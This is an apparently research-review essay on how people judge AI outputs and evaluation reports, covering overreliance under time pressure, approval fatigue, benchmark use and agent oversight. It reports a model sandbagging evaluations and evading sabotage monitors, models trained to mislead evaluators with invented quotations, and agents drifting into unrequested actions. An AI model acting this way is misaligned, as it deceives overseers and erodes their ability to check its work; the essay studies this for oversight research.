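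Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so 95.5% probably means 21 of 22 judgements. The texts averaged about four steps, and the errors were wrong calculations or false premises that readers could check against the problem. An agent that hides its purpose may not leave errors that readers can check this way. Participants also preferred a format with which they performed poorly. It set out a plan before carrying it out, and with it they found 57.1% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct texts.

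When readers can't check the steps, reasoning text seems to help them accept right answers more than reject wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people science and mathematics questions that most of them could not solve, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The 25 people who saw full reasoning text accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for the 25 who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 54% of the wrong ones.

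Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text increases false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but in their own figures that share falls from 47% to 42%. A group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted fewer of the wrong answers (47%), but each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

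Developers usually have language models read the reasoning first. But *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that these monitors tended to react to the wording of individual passages rather than to the misbehaviour as a whole, and often disagreed with one another.

### OpenAI's statement on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the new model was less monitorable than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the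 decrease "substantial".

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. Its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so the findings don't mean that Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI also found no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on reasoning text, some of the difference could reflect less revealing text rather than better behaviour.

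The main consequence for human readers is that innocent-looking reasoning text is now weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that incriminating text appears in 80% of bad runs and 1% of good ones. Finding none then cuts the odds that a run is bad by a factor of about five (0.99/0.20). If the 80% falls to 40%, finding none cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.65 (0.99/0.60). Incriminating text would still raise the odds 40-fold, down from 80-fold, so it would be a mistake to dismiss reasoning text altogether.

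Most people outside the company that developed a model can't read its original reasoning. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead. Summaries are easier to understand. In Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, raters scored their understanding of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for the raw text and 4.55 for summaries. But a summary can omit the only incriminating sentence, and the reader can't tell. OpenAI concludes that developers need more than a model's reasoning text to audit its alignment.

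## Experiments on time pressure and workload

Programmers who fixed a silent defect had spent longer on the task than those who missed one, but the researchers did not vary the time available. Several experiments since 2020 have deliberately put people under time pressure. Participants judged single verdicts or answers from an AI system, usually within seconds or minutes, so the results apply most directly to someone working through a queue of alerts or agent summaries. The experiments did not test people reading system cards or benchmark tables against a deadline.

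### Advice before or after a first judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), participants played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Written rules linked each alien's symptoms to five medicines, so everything a participant needed was on the screen. Some aliens had two medicines that worked, one better than the other. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short reason.

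Two timers created the time pressure. One counted down the session. The other gave participants 60 seconds per alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers. Participants could continue after the 60 seconds ran out.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers. Overreliance was the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that participants gave as their final answer. A second-best medicine earned half a point for accuracy.

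| AI advice | Overreliance, no timers → timers | Accuracy, no timers → timers | Seconds per alien, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |
| Before the participant answered | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| After a first answer | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
| A random mix of these | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |

Pressure significantly increased overreliance when the advice came first. Among people under pressure, those who had to answer before seeing the advice overrelied less, but they took 14 seconds longer per alien. It is less clear whether answering first reduces the effect of pressure. Under pressure, overreliance rose by 8 points when people answered first and by 18 points when the advice came first, but with about 46 people in each group, the published standard errors are too large to establish that the increases differ.

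People who overrelied more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the last ten. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that about two thirds of participants stayed in the same half of the ranking, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Swaroop and colleagues interpret this as a stable personal trait, although answers to standard personality questions hardly predicted it. Some of the stability may instead reflect how good people were at the puzzles or which form of advice they received.

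An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant increase in overreliance. Participants who had worked with a timer kept up their faster pace after it was turned off. People who normally review in a hurry may therefore not slow down when they have more time.

### Less evidence, or too much weight on the verdict

Hurried people might follow an AI system more because they gather less evidence of their own. They might also be anchored, which means that the first figure or verdict they see pulls their judgement towards it more than it should. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a formula that separates the two:

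odds of an answer = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI's verdict)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A perfectly rational reader has all three exponents at 1. An anchored reader has β above 1.

Suppose a teacher is predicting whether a student will pass, starting from even odds. The student's file favours "fail" by 3 to 1. An AI system that is right 70% of the time predicts a pass, which favours "pass" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Together they favour "fail" by about 1.3 to 1, so the teacher should overrule the system. If β is 1.5, she treats the prediction as favouring "pass" by about 3.6 to 1 and follows it. She would also follow it with β at 1 if she had time to read only part of the file and that part favoured "fail" by 2 to 1. An observer would see the same decision in both cases, though only the first involves a bias.

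Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time on this kind of prediction with 47 people recruited online. The AI system was a simple statistical model that predates current language models. The researchers reversed its verdicts on eight cases it had got right and mixed these with ordinary cases. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed verdicts when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 2 to 27 percentage points. No group worked without AI verdicts, so the improvement could come from weaker anchoring or from reading more of the file.

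In a second experiment, with 479 people, two groups had the same 25 seconds, but only one saw the AI's verdict. On cases where the system was wrong and had low confidence, the group without the verdict got 61.8% right and the group with it got 37.5%. Labelling the system's confidence as low raised the second figure to 43.8%. Across all cases, every group scored between 61% and 62%, because the verdicts helped people when the system was right.

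The verdict strongly influenced participants, but part of that influence was reasonable. The researchers had told them that the system was 85% accurate and had chosen practice cases that confirmed it, while its accuracy on the test cases was only 60%. Someone who believes the 85% figure should put the odds that the verdict is right at almost 6 to 1. The false accuracy figure may have misled these participants as much as anchoring did.

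van Rossum (2025), in a master's thesis, looked at the decision process more closely with 74 people who judged images resembling QR codes. Advice mainly shifted the point from which people started weighing the evidence, and more so under time pressure. That fits anchoring better than it fits a change in how well people took in the image.

### Hurrying the second look

Time pressure can also make people follow AI advice less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, participants followed the AI more when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

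The order of events may explain why this result seems to contradict the alien experiment. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, participants already had their own answer when the suggestion arrived, and they generally stuck to it. Perhaps people in a hurry favour whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. The small rise in overreliance among people who treated aliens before seeing advice doesn't fit this idea well, but the time limits in that experiment applied to both phases, and a rushed first answer is easier to abandon.

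Asking reviewers for their own judgement first is a remedy with its own risk, because those in a hurry may then dismiss good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the same arrangement in medicine. People reading X-rays saw the AI's findings either immediately or only after making their own diagnosis.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of tissue images, average reliance on the AI's estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 560 judgements. Average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without pressure and 3.63 with it. The averages don't distinguish good advice from bad, but they suggest that people under time pressure may rely more on a system without feeling less sure of the result.

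### Answers that survive a quick check

Language models can make a short check less useful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Human evaluators judged answers that small models gave before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

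| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings from general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were right. The evaluators did not reduce their effort either. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

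The evidence that evaluators could find in that time changed after the model was trained. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a person reading at an ordinary speed gets through perhaps a fifth of that in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to rely partly on the model's own argument, and the trained models were better at choosing or inventing quotations to support a wrong answer. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards testing it instead.

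Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how many of these mistakes a longer review would have prevented. The models were also far weaker than those in use in 2026. But a reader who knows that a model was trained on human approval has a reason to give less weight to a three-minute check that found no problems in its answer.

### Many uneventful checks

Reviewers may also pay less attention after seeing hundreds of harmless items, even when they have enough time for each one. For example, coding agents repeatedly ask for permission to run a command or change a file, and nearly every request may be routine. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to what one approves. Alert fatigue is the same problem with warnings, and most monitors of rare events make it worse because a high share of their alerts are false.

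Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to step in. The paper is a position paper and reports no new measurements. The evidence it cites includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings make the claim plausible for agents, but they don't show whether reviewers miss more of an agent's errors in the fourth hour than in the first.

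Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve more, developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours output that is easy to approve. Wen and colleagues' results support the last step. However, the ratings used for the first row of the table above came from people with no time limit, so the effect does not require tired or hurried raters. That study did not test whether such raters make the effect worse.

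To detect fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Practice could produce the same pattern, and so could a predictable agent. Their suggestion of planting known errors, which they call canaries, gives clearer evidence, especially if the organisation also tracks false alarms. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as

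d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of planted errors and 10% of good work in the first hour, which gives a d′ of 2.1. If the figures later fall to 60% and 4%, d′ is 2.0. The reviewer can still tell good from bad but now wants more evidence before objecting, which may be sensible if problems have been rare. If they fall to 60% and 10%, d′ is 1.5 and the reviewer has become worse at telling the two apart. Only the second result points to lost attention, and it would justify the breaks and rotation between tasks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

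They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. People may well adapt, but the alien experiment shows that they can do so by getting faster rather than more careful.

The amount of text adds to the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) excluded traces longer than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass. Reading that much ordinary prose would take more than two hours. In the 95 failed runs analysed, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before the failure became visible. A reader who starts at the failure and works backwards may run out of time before reaching the cause. The study had no human readers,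 and a language model did the annotation.

### From quick verdicts to longer reports

People who read system cards usually have more time than these participants, but they probably lack evidence in the same way. Someone with an hour for a long document will read the summary and a few tables, and depend on whoever chose what went into them.

A reasonable guess is that readers anchor on the developer's conclusion when a system card opens with it, because they are in a similar position to the people who saw the AI's advice first. Researchers could test this guess by giving some reviewers only the results, asking them to write down a conclusion, and then showing them the developer's.

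### When quick acceptance makes sense

Accepting an output without much checking may be a reasonable choice. In the alien game, participants who saw advice first could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes under pressure, compared with about 16 without it. At the accuracies they achieved, they would score roughly 22 points instead of 12. The instructions asked them to treat as many aliens as they could, and half of the recommendations that counted towards overreliance were for a medicine that worked.

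Checking is worthwhile when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, c is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss from missing it and k is the cost of checking. Suppose an agent's work is wrong 5% of the time, and a ten-minute review catches 60% of errors. The review pays for itself only if a missed error costs more than about five and a half hours. For a formatting change, accepting the work is sensible. For a command that could delete customer data, it isn't, even though the two permission requests may look much alike.

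The calculation also needs a realistic value for p. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study had reason to think the system was wrong 15% of the time, but it was wrong on 40% of the test cases. The trade-off also doesn't explain Wen and colleagues' results. Their evaluators were paid more for correct judgements and used the time they had, but still approved more wrong answers.

If people do weigh downsides in this way, they should rely less on AI when mistakes carry larger penalties. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used fake hotel reviews with bonuses, penalties and a time limit, and found that pressure could make reliance either more or less appropriate. A registered trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, tests the effect of penalties more directly. Participants count objects with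 and without an AI recommendation, and the penalty for a wrong count is set at one of three levels. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of 7 October 2026.

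## Interviews and observation: how professionals use reports at work

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the report, the question and the deadline, whereas people at work can look for other evidence, ask a colleague or ignore the report. Interviews and observation show which reports professionals use, what they do with them and what reasons they give. These methods can't show how often professionals misread a report, because the samples are small, researchers often recruit people through their own contacts, and an interviewer usually can't check whether someone's conclusions were right.

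### Data scientists and planted problems

One observational study could check whether participants noticed problems, because the researchers had planted them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met in their work. The researchers then built those problems into a task and watched 11 other data scientists attempt it.

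Each participant got data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, charts explaining the model, and a printed tutorial. Six participants got a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, such as age, so that each effect can be drawn as a curve. The other five got a more complex model and charts from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

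| Problem | What there was to notice | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Several names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker", meant the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns both recorded education, which made each look less important | 3 of 11 |
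| Arbitrary categories | Working hours were grouped into wide bands, such as 30 to 60 hours a week | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A model trained on data from 1994 might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants got credit for noticing a problem if they showed any confusion or suspicion, or said that more testing was needed. Even so, they noticed fewer than three of the six problems on average.

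That average combines two very different results. For the last two problems in the table, the researchers' questions hinted at the answer, for example by asking whether the model would work on current data. Data scientists rarely get such hints at work. Participants noticed these two problems in 18 of 22 cases. The other four problems were hidden in the data, and the questions asked only how a feature such as age related to income. Participants noticed those in 11 of 44 cases, or 25%.

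The altered ages show how someone can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate chart. The model had learned from the altered data, so its predictions jumped at age 38. The chart correctly showed this jump, but that was no evidence that people of 38 really earn more than people of 37 or 39. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with the chart, and reported the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same altered ages, so its agreement with the chart could not reveal the problem.

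On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. Two participants reacted the opposite way and made little use of the charts. One of them was annoyed, with good reason, that different charts used different scales, which many others missed. But anyone who gives up on the charts also misses the evidence in them, such as the jump at 38.

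### Charts as grounds for deployment

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

Participants who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not detectably less confident in the explanations and did not rate the model as detectably less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above the neutral point. One participant who had seen a rearranged chart listed a college education, a full-time job, marriage and being white as signs of a high income, and concluded that this "makes actual sense". Most census features have some plausible connection with income, so it is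 easy to invent a story for almost any ranking.

Some participants treated the charts as grounds for deployment, but most of those who gave high ratings relied on intuition from earlier projects, and one mentioned that the performance figures looked good. This may help explain why rearranging the charts had so little effect on the ratings, since someone who approves a model because it is about 90% accurate doesn't need the charts. The survey is therefore better evidence that people approve models without studying the explanation than that the explanation persuades them.

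Few participants could say what the charts measured. On charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the axis showing the score, and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. On charts that summarised the whole model, both figures were 1.9%. Almost half repeated the axis title, and about as many didn't understand the axis at all. People often mistook the score, which shows how much a feature contributes, for the model's prediction. Someone making this mistake might read a score of 0.5 for age as a 50% chance of a high income.

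Asking for a definition is a demanding test, since a person can use a ranking sensibly without knowing its units. The survey also included multiple-choice questions about reading the charts. Participants who did better on these were more confident that they understood the charts (correlation 0.49). Confidence was therefore a more useful guide to understanding here than in many of the experiments with agents and specifications. The GAM charts were easier to read than the SHAP charts.

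More experienced participants, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to give lower ratings for deployment. Some who gave low ratings asked about the jump in the late thirties or wanted more test results. Understanding the charts may have made them more cautious, but experienced people may also be slower to approve any model. The study used simple models of tabular data and took place well before language models were common at work. Its main finding closely resembles a result from the later experiments on agents, where people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

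### What benchmark scores decide

People who choose a language model often start from its published scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or had decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewees included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

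All the interviewees used scores to compare models. In product development, people looked for a mistake when a score was lower than expected, sometimes late at night before a release. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In research, a higher score could also be an achievement in itself. One team leader said that journals and conferences won't publish a new method unless it beats the existing scores.

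Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a model from being deployed, but a high score doesn't guarantee deployment. This is reasonable, because a model that fails textbook questions about medicine is unlikely to be much use in a clinic, while one that passes may still do badly with patients. The interviews support the claim about high scores better than the claim about low ones. The "hammer blow" remark came from someone in research, and a software developer who worked on products had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

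Participants gave several reasons why a score often wasn't enough to make a decision. An AI engineer described a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from this whether to use one of them now or wait for a model that reaches 95%. If people score only 60% on the same questions, the models are doing very well, but the firm still has to decide how many mistakes it can accept. Another engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier.

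Policy readers wanted to know what a model could do in absolute terms, such as whether it could help someone cause serious harm, which a ranking of models doesn't show. A medical AI researcher had found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. A scientist who built safety tests for a product couldn't rely on public benchmarks, because his company had its own definition of safe behaviour.

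The usual measure in speech recognition, word error rate, matched users' concerns better. It counts the mistakes in a transcript, which is close to what users of a transcription system care about. But even a developer who was happy with this measure wanted speakers of each language to spend a few hours trying to make the system fail.

Many participants wrote their own tests to fill the gap. One participant kept the test data private so that no model could be trained on it. Another participant's company used no automated tests because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for such tests to detect. Participants in all three groups thought that people should also try a model directly. One policy researcher valued this because it would still work when new kinds of model had made today's benchmarks obsolete.

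Developers usually tried their models themselves because outside testers are expensive. The interviews don't show whether trying a model led to better conclusions than a benchmark would have. Developers can count only the mistakes they recognise. As in the experiment with shoppers' descriptions, someone who can't detect a medical model's mistakes may overrate it.

Participants also described pressure to use scores they didn't find informative. One ran popular benchmarks because everyone else did, and the venture capitalist said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". The scientist who built safety tests said his team rarely reported a single number, because an improvement on one measure often came with a loss on another. This annoyed the developers, who wanted one number to aim for.

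Most product and policy readers say they are careful not to read too much into benchmarks. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, which Hardy and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of the study. Their appendix suggests that scores mattered more than some of the general remarks imply. They marked 10 interview passages where a decision followed directly from a score, 14 where a score influenced a decision and two where it made no difference. These counts don't show how often professionals rely on scores, because the decisions may have been small, such as a change to the training data, and one talkative person could have supplied several of the passages.

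### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft, and most used coding agents every day. They did much of their checking after the agent had finished, by reading the changed code, running tests or asking another language model to review the work.

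Developers checked code more or less closely depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly what the code did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, which is sensible if a mistake there does little harm.

Few participants watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had already divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly and which were fairly easy to check. Another possible reason is that some participants found it unreliable to correct an agent partway through. One participant usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. If the agent has to start again anyway, watching it saves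 only the time it would have spent finishing a failed attempt. That saving grows when an agent works for hours, so these interviews may not reflect how people supervise longer tasks.

Participants relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns, instead of reading the log. One participant had noticed that an agent would begin to do things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. These signs are easy to notice, but they don't reveal failures that happen early in a run, such as an agent deleting the wrong file in its first minute.

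Participants also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, since a plan is much easier to read than code. But the study of coding sessions found that an agent's summary tends to match the plan more closely when the agent has departed from the plan, so comparing the summary with the plan can falsely reassure reviewers.

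Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But someone would then have to judge whether the tests ruled out every serious failure, and participants in the robot games found that kind of judgement difficult.

As a third shortcut, participants skimmed the function names, the agent's explanations or its diagram of its own changes. Skimming can reveal a missing component or a function with no purpose, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong calculation inside a function that belongs there.

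Developers also tended to trust agents when they didn't know enough to check the agents' work. One developer who had known the programming language Go for less than a month released a feature written in it, after reviewing every line and thinking they "looked legit". Asking reviewers whether they read the code therefore isn't enough, since a person can read all of it without being able to recognise a mistake.

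Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed. The value of this check depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so about 6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, 20% of the answers they agree on are wrong, the same error rate as using one agent. Agents trained on similar material probably fall between these cases.

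Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Participants found it harder to understand code they hadn't written, and agents produced a lot of it. An agent might also change something else when it fixed a mistake, so some developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix. The researchers didn't record how often the reviewed code turned out to be wrong, so their interviews explain why people take these shortcuts but not which ones are worth the risk. Tests with known defects would be needed to show that.

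### Formats designed with readers

Researchers have also used interviews to design better documents. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) interviewed people about model cards that let readers explore the documentation and try the model. Researchers also interviewed 10 users for BenchmarkCards, a standard format for describing benchmarks.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that collects published results and shows what information is missing for each score. They also reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run AI evaluations or use them in policy work. The abstract mentions 10 interviews, but the list of participants has 12. At publication in June 2026, the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper).

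The site traces each score to the specific test that produced it. For example, a reader may see that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The site shows that this is the share of correct answers on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark. It also gives four signals of how well the result is documented.

| Signal | Question | How the site answers it | What it leaves open |
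|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the test? | Looks for basic settings, such as the limit on the length of the model's output. For agents, it also looks for the evaluation plan and limits | Whether a repeat would give the same score |
| Completeness | How much documentation is there? | Calculates how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in | Whether the test is a good one |
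| Provenance and risk | Who reported the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | Shows whether the score came from the developer or someone else, and copies risk labels from an existing collection | Risks that the collection doesn't list |
| Comparability | Can readers compare the scores? | Flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% between setups or organisations | Whether the difference is due to chance |

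Reuel and colleagues found that at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside organisation had reported a model's results on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside organisations' records contained 16.6% of them.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where scores from different organisations could be compared, they differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, for instance, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

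The 181 groups are a tiny part of the collection, so they don't show that half of all published scores would change if someone else ran the test. Some differences may also be matching errors. The paper's example of a large disagreement is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on a benchmark when one organisation ran it and 61.8% when another did. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

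The completeness figure needs even more care. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). But the site takes most of this information from a separate collection of automatically generated descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The low median therefore probably reflects gaps in the collection more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators. Similarly, a setting missing from the site may appear in a developer's own system card, and its absence doesn't mean the test was badly run.

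In the interviews, technical readers wanted to see the exact settings, while policy readers had little time and wanted a clear conclusion. The site therefore presents the signals in two views of the same record. One lists the missing settings by name, and the other has a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

People who tried the site generally liked it. One said it was better than their other ways of reviewing results, and another thought it would save a great deal of time. But the researchers had recruited participants through their own networks and were asking about a tool they had built, so some may have praised it out of politeness. The researchers have yet to test the site's usability systematically. The interviews about all three formats can show what readers want and find confusing, but not whether any of the formats leads readers to more accurate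 conclusions.

Pointing out gaps may not be enough. In the experiment on incomplete explanations, most participants read too much into a chart despite a note about what it covered. Reuel and colleagues also warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only the documentation. A warning that appears on 96.5% of results does little to help readers tell strong evidence from weak, and they may learn to ignore it or start to dismiss sound results.

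Researchers could test for both mistakes by showing people the same results with and without the signals and asking which of several conclusions the results support. Some of the conclusions would have to be well supported, because otherwise a format that made readers distrust everything would appear to work. Others have made a similar comparison between the Impact Assessment Card and a full report.

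## Surveys and framing experiments: who issued the report and how it is presented

The Evaluation Cards site shows whether a score came from the developer or from someone else. Readers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much that should matter. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A reader is 80% sure that an AI system is safe, and then learns that it passed an evaluation. The value of the pass depends on how often the evaluator passes safe systems and how often it passes unsafe ones:

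odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (share of safe systems that pass / share of unsafe systems that pass)

A reader who is 80% sure that a system is safe puts the odds at 4 to 1. If the evaluator passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, a pass multiplies those odds by about 3.2, and the reader should be about 93% sure. If the evaluator instead passes 70% of unsafe systems, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, and the reader should be about 84% sure.

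| Evaluator | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 93% | 22% |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 84% | 40% |
| Very reluctant to fail anyone | 99% | 70% | 85% | 12% |

A reader who thinks the strict and the lenient evaluator are equally likely to have run the test should be about 88% sure after a pass.

Readers can err by trusting a lenient evaluator's pass as much as a strict one's, or by dismissing a sound warning because they distrust its source. The last row of the table shows how much information the second mistake can lose. A pass from an evaluator that hardly ever fails anyone offers little reassurance, but a fail from that evaluator is the most informative result in the table. A developer that publishes bad news about its own product is often in the same position, so readers who distrust companies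 should discount the companies' good news much more than their bad news. An exception is a warning that also works as advertising, such as a claim that a model is dangerously capable.

### Labels and certificates

A label summarises an evaluation in a few symbols and sometimes names whoever certified the result. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people about AI labels that looked like the EU's energy labels for household appliances. Most had technical jobs, and 11 had at least some experience of training models. The labels gave two image classifiers colour-coded ratings for energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness, and an overall score that combined them.

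Participants liked the labels because they were quick to read, but often misunderstood them. One participant thought a robust model was one that "hallucinates very little", whereas on this label robustness meant that the classifier still worked on deliberately altered images. Another asked what a green rating meant for him, and others couldn't tell how the ratings produced the overall score. The head of an AI startup said that people who knew the label would no longer need to read the sources, because "you just know how good [the models] are". But in the same interview, he doubted that he could rely on something so specific and said he would rather test models himself.

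When the researchers asked who should issue such labels, the most popular answer was an independent central body, though participants struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that an authority might not be objective. One mentioned bribery, and another pointed out that producers had gamed the labels for organic food. Some participants preferred an open system that developers could use to label their own models, because anyone could then check the result. One said a good explanation seemed to matter more than the publisher's name.

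Both preferences fit the formula because both would make it harder for a poor model to get a good label. An independent body has less reason to be lenient, and an open procedure lets outsiders catch a false rating. However, outsiders can only repeat the measurements if they have access to the model. Anyone can download the image classifiers in this study, but few people outside a company can test its unreleased models, so readers have to depend much more on the evaluator for those.

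The interviews record what people say they would trust, which may differ from what they would do. The researchers also designed the labels, and five participants had previously worked with at least one of the researchers.

Experiments on whether labels increase trust have had mixed results. Fischer and colleagues cite one by Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in which certification labels increased trust in AI, and one by Wischnewski and colleagues (2024), which found no evidence of an increase. Wischnewski and her colleagues explained their result with a theory that labels matter most for systems people trust moderately. Bayes' rule gives much the same pattern, since a pass from the strict evaluator should raise a belief of 50% to 76%, but a belief of 95% only to 98%. People who already trust a system may therefore understand a label correctly and still hardly change their minds.

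### Numbers and length as signs of quality

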